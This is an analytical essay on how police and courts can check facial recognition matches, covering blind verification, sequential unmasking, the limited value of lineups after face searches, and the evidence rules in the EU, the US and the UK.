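After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner attributed a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to somebody else. The later examiners knew that the FBI had already made an identification, which may have swayed them. But the two men's prints were also unusually similar, so examiners who didn't know this might have made the same mistake. We can't tell from this case which problem mattered more.

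One experiment suggests that knowing a colleague's conclusion harms experts' judgment less than we might expect. Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim (2009) gave fingerprint examiners prints to verify and told some of them that an internationally known expert had already reached a conclusion. These examiners made fewer errors than the control group because they gave fewer definite answers of any kind. Novices in a similar experiment, however, tended to adopt a wrong conclusion when given one. The experts may also have suspected a trick, which they would not do when verifying a trusted colleague's routine work.

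Nobody has shown directly that blind verification catches many more errors in casework than ordinary verification. I still think it is worth having, because the Maryland face experiment found that laypeople accept more wrong matches when they see someone else's answer, and most police who review face matches are not experts.

Withholding the first reviewer's name and notes isn't enough to make a check blind. A supervisor who receives only candidates that operators have approved still knows what the operator decided in each case. To prevent this, the force would have to mix in some candidates that operators had rejected, or pairs known to show different people. Mismatches would then be less rare, which should help her notice them, and the force could measure how many wrong matches its supervisors accept, which it currently can't do.

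Combining separate judgements of faces works well when the people making them are good at the task. In the 2018 test in which one examiner and the leading algorithm together made no errors, averaging the ratings of four professional examiners did just as well. None of the four knew the others' ratings. A small police force is unlikely to have four such examiners, but it could send its most serious cases to a national unit that has them.

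### Linear sequential unmasking

In linear sequential unmasking, a method Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, an examiner records a judgement of the evidence before seeing information that could bias it. A fingerprint examiner first studies the crime-scene mark by itself, notes its features and records how confident she is in them. She sees the suspect's print only after that. She may then revise her notes within limits, and the record shows what she changed. She never sees information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.

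An examiner who doesn't start with the crime scene mark may find in it whatever the suspect's print has led them to look for. Ulery and colleagues found signs of this in a 2015 study of 170 examiners, who annotated the features of each crime scene mark before and during the comparison. In 90% of the comparisons that ended in an identification, the examiner had added or removed features after seeing the other print. Most of those identifications were right, so revising the notes isn't necessarily a mistake. But in the one false identification, the examiner had added nearly all the supposedly matching features during the comparison. A supervisor who could see both sets of notes would have had good reason to be suspicious.

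That study shows that the method leaves a useful record. It doesn't show that examiners who follow the method make fewer errors, and no published trial in casework seems to have shown this. The recommendation rests mainly on experiments in which irrelevant information biased examiners. Withholding the information presumably prevents the bias, since people can't be swayed by what they don't know. The benefit of the sequence is less certain when the examiner will eventually see everything. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged a defendant before seeing the AI's rating often changed their minds afterwards.

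An operator running a face search could use the method by listing the features visible in the still, such as the shape of an ear or a scar, before opening the candidate list. The agency could also hide arrest records until the operator has chosen. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, some fingerprint examiners also want to remove the software's scores and shuffle the candidate list. Unlike hiding arrest records, this removes information about whether two faces match, and examiners in one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments missed more true matches when the list was shuffled. It might be better for one operator to see the ranking and a second to judge the shuffled faces.

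### Why a lineup adds less than it seems to

Detectives often test a facial recognition match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph alongside photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The witness has not seen the software's answer, so the check is blind. It still isn't independent, because the software and the witness both rely on how much the suspect looks like the culprit.

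Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

*odds of guilt after = odds before × (chance the witness picks a guilty suspect ÷ chance the witness picks this suspect if he is innocent)*

Suppose that after the face match the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and that the witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If she would pick an innocent one 10% of the time, her identification multiplies the odds of guilt by six and raises the probability to 86%. If she would pick an innocent one 40% of the time because he closely resembles the culprit, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 60%. The last column of the table covers the case where three such witnesses all pick him without conferring.

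| Chance that a witness picks the suspect if he is innocent | Probability of guilt after one identification | After three identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 96% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

Three witnesses who pick a close lookalike are weaker evidence than one witness who picks an ordinary suspect. If an innocent man looks so much like the culprit that witnesses would pick either equally often, no number of witnesses can distinguish the two. A jury would find this very hard to see, because three people who agree look like overwhelming proof.

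In a fair lineup of six, even a witness who always picks somebody should choose an innocent suspect only one time in six. *Too good to be true* (2016), a mathematical paper on unanimous evidence, lists several ways this rate can rise above chance, including when the suspect happens to look more like the perpetrator than the fillers do. When a face search produced the suspect, that resemblance is expected, because the search is designed to find someone who looks like the perpetrator.

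Looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent man's phone any more likely to have been near the shop. Suppose phone records would place 80% of guilty suspects there at the time, and 2% of innocent ones. Starting from the same even odds, a phone near the shop raises the probability of guilt to 98%, and a phone somewhere else lowers it to 17%. One such record is stronger evidence than all three witnesses in the 40% row, and unlike them it has a good chance of clearing an innocent man.

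### Lineups built from real searches

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology tested the problem directly in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). They had 104 students learn the face of a "culprit" by examining one photograph of him and then sorting eight others by whether they showed him. After a one-minute break, the students saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits.

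Some lineups contained the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the innocent man whom face recognition software ranked as most similar to him among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. Each culprit's five fillers stayed the same.

| Suspect in the lineup | Student picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
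| Innocent top match from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Innocent top match from 5,000 photographs | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Innocent top match from 24,000 photographs | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often when he came from the largest collection as when he came from the smallest. With these rates in the formula, an identification raises a 50% chance of guilt to 87% when the suspect comes from the smallest collection and to 73% when he comes from the largest.

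The size of the effect is uncertain. The 24,000-photograph lineups appeared only in the second phase, which used different students and replaced two of the six culprits, while the figures for the smaller collections pool both phases. The students also picked fillers somewhat more often in these lineups, although the choice of fillers did not depend on the size of the search. Some of the rise in picks of the innocent suspect may therefore reflect students who were readier to pick anyone, or faces that were harder to remember. The innocent suspect's share of all picks rose from 20% to 32%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Only six lookalikes came from the largest collection, so one or two unusually close resemblances could account for much of the result.

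The abstract also reports that larger collections made witnesses more confident in their wrong identifications, but the evidence for this is weak. Mean confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest collection, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the smallest, and the difference between the largest and smallest was not significant. These averages also include students who picked a filler. Students who picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit were clearly more confident (7.5), so a witness's confidence at the time is still somewhat informative.

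Real searches are probably worse for an innocent suspect. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest covered about 49 million photographs, some 2,000 times as many as the largest collection in the experiment. The difference in plausible matches is smaller, because all the photographs in the experiment showed Black men, and software rarely confuses people of different sexes or ages. Even so, a state database will contain many more lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues expect that having a trained operator choose from the top of the list would not reduce the risk much, since all the faces near the top of a long list look like the culprit. Real witnesses have also usually had one frightening glimpse of the culprit, while the participants had several minutes with five clear photographs of him.

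Better software doesn't solve the problem, and may make the human check harder. The same paper describes a 2024 study in which Clothier and colleagues gave people candidate lists from older and newer systems. The newer systems were more accurate, but the wrong faces on their lists looked more like the culprit, so people found him less often when he was listed and chose someone else more often when he was not.

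Police could try to make the lineup fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. They could look for fillers on the candidate list, but a filler must be known to be innocent, and one of the other men on the list could be the culprit. Detectives would have to use only men who could not have done it, such as those in prison that day. The similar faces would also make the lineup harder for a witness who remembers the culprit only roughly, so some guilty suspects would escape identification.

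The benefit could still outweigh that harm. In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people using suspects with a distinctive feature, such as a scar or a black eye. When police let such a suspect stand out, witnesses pick him more often and are worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. A suspect who is the only close lookalike in the lineup stands out in a subtler way, so the effect may differ.

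A witness who has already seen the suspect's face is an even weaker check. In *Digital Detectives* (Elphick, Philpot and colleagues, 2021), 285 people watched a film of a mock crime, and some then looked through a mock social media site that included either the culprit or a lookalike. Those who had seen the lookalike were less likely to identify the culprit when he later appeared in a lineup. A detective who shows a witness the face match before a lineup risks the same effect.

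If the database holds several photographs of the man whom the software ranked first, police can easily check whether his other photographs also rank near the top. Research that Argueta and colleagues cite suggests that if those photographs don't, the person in the probe image may not be in the database at all. This check still relies on faces, but it tests whether the man looks like the culprit in general or only in one picture.

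### Rules that require a second check

The European Union's AI Act requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify an identification by remote biometric software, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. But one of them can be the operator who ran the search, and the Act does not bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer. Both can meet the rule by comparing the same two photographs. National or EU law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained, on the grounds that the check is disproportionate.

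A separate provision of the EU AI Act prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the output of a search of recorded images. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the ones described here to as late as December 2027.

The Act also gives much of the responsibility to the wrong party. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the supplier has the duty to help people stay aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the agency that uses the system. The agency has to assign oversight to competent people, but the supplier has no control over how many matches a supervisor must review.

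American rules on facial recognition focus on corroboration, meaning other evidence that supports the match. The rules in the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit are among the strictest. Detroit police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup. The settlement also required training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

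Indiana has made a similar rule law. Police there have had to follow a set procedure for lineups since July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars them from holding a lineup after a face search has identified a suspect unless other evidence also supports the belief that he committed the crime. This is the right order, because the detective finds other evidence, such as that the suspect's phone was near the shop, before his resemblance to the culprit can mislead a witness.

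The provision doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, so a similar baseball cap might be enough. It also covers only lineups, so it doesn't apply if a detective skips the lineup. Another section of the Indiana Code allows the defence to use a police breach of the lineup rules to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. That helps a defendant who goes to trial, but not one who has already spent months in jail or pleaded guilty.

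Other states regulate what police may rely on or tell a judge. The table compares the main rules by whether they require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

| Rule | Main requirement | Evidence that does not depend on the face |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Two people separately confirm the identification | Not required |
| Detroit settlement | Independent, reliable evidence before a lineup | Required |
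| Indiana | Other evidence before a lineup | Apparently required, but undefined |
| Maryland | Independently obtained evidence as well as the match to establish probable cause | Unclear, because a court might accept a lineup |
| Washington State | The match may not be the sole basis for probable cause | Not required |
| Virginia | Police may not use the match in a warrant application to establish probable cause | Not required |

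Virginia's rule keeps a face match from the judge so that she can't give it too much weight. But she may still read that a witness picked the suspect from a lineup, and without knowing about the search, she can't tell that the witness was choosing between a lookalike found by the search and five other people. It would be safer to tell her about the search and require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance.

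Nobody seems to have measured how well police comply with any of these rules. The Washington Post's report of arrests that broke departments' own rules suggests that a written requirement is not enough. Detroit may now run too few searches to tell. A state could require police to record what other evidence they had and when they obtained it, and have an inspector read a random sample of the files. The time matters because evidence that a detective finds after an arrest, even if it is good, didn't protect the person she arrested.

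On 4 November 2026, the British government announced plans for a new law on police use of biometrics. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will give police specific powers and obligations and create an independent body to monitor compliance. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that there will be independent tests of facial recognition for bias and a legal code of practice. If a force fails to comply, the new body could in extreme cases ask a court to stop it from using the technology.

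The tests will examine whether the software treats people differently by age, sex or race, which is a separate question from whether officers believe it too readily. The announcement contains no rule on corroborating a match before an arrest, though the code of practice could include one. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and whether the new body will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

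The Home Office also says that from 2027 forces will be able to use more accurate software for searching recorded images. That should reduce wrong matches. If Clothier and colleagues are right, the wrong matches that remain will be harder for people to spot, so a rule on other evidence would become more useful.

### The defence as a check

A defence lawyer has more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in a face match, but she has to know about the search first. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to the case, but courts have disagreed about whether this covers the details of a face search.

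In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused to order a new trial for a man who had not received the other photographs on the candidate list. The court reasoned that he could not show that any of the other men looked like the culprit, but he could hardly have shown this without seeing the photographs.

A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery, a state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him from photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information on the facial recognition software, its error rates, any editing of the picture, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. A defence lawyer can use this information to explain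 to a jury why the computer match and the two witness identifications may not be independent evidence.

Maryland and Washington State now require disclosure by law. Disclosure helps only if the case lasts long enough, and most American convictions come from guilty pleas. In Britain, PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, recommends that a force using facial recognition should have a clear policy and a record of its testing and verification ready before someone asks for them at trial. If the record included how often the force's reviewers accept wrong matches, it would be the first direct evidence a court had about automation bias in that force.

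Judges can also refuse to admit unreliable evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's methods to be reliable, and lawyers can cross-examine her about them. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted that a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system, and doesn't know how it works, may be able to present its result without meeting that standard.

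The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives the version published in August 2025, which applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and require the side offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice.

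An accompanying note lists considerations for judges, including whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether someone can reproduce the result. Testing in similar conditions would be valuable for face searches, because a system that does very well with passport photographs may do badly with a dark still from a ceiling camera. However, all the listed considerations concern the software, and none covers how well the operator who chose the face performs, although the operator's choice is part of the method.

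The note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. General warnings of this kind did not improve people's bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, so I would not expect this one to help much.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to send the rule's new draft out for comment yet, and the committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the effort, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

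Even if Rule 707 passed, it would miss most of the cases in which automation bias is likely. It would cover evidence at trial, but a face match is usually a lead that prosecutors never show the jury. Instead, they call a witness who picked the suspect from a lineup, and no rule on AI applies to that testimony. The federal rules of evidence also mostly don't apply to warrant applications, bail hearings or sentencing, where judges see face matches and risk scores.

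### What judges can ask

For those earlier decisions, judges have guidance instead of rules. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, publishes short "bench cards" for judges. NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* is for judges who must decide quickly and hear from only one side. It names facial recognition as a tool that calls for closer scrutiny, and covers how to evaluate the information's source, reliability and sufficiency. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* advises judges to ask about the evidence's source, chain of custody (who has handled it) and metadata, and how it was verified. It suggests appointing a neutral expert in technically difficult cases.

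Questions about custody and metadata help detect a fake or altered picture. They help much less against automation bias, because a wrong face match can come from a genuine picture that police have handled correctly. The question about verification matters most, but an officer can truthfully answer that an operator, a supervisor and a witness have all confirmed the match. In *AI in Court*, Chen describes mock trials in New Zealand where the judges considered a fictional police tool whose results people had checked. Chen says it was arguable whether those checks meant anything if the people were not experts.

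A judge could learn more by asking whether each check could have come out differently if the software had picked the wrong man. A supervisor who compared the same two photographs would probably still have agreed with the match, and the witness might have too. Phone records, a fingerprint from the till or an employer's timesheet would probably have contradicted it. If the officer has no such evidence, the judge can ask why not and how long it would take to obtain.
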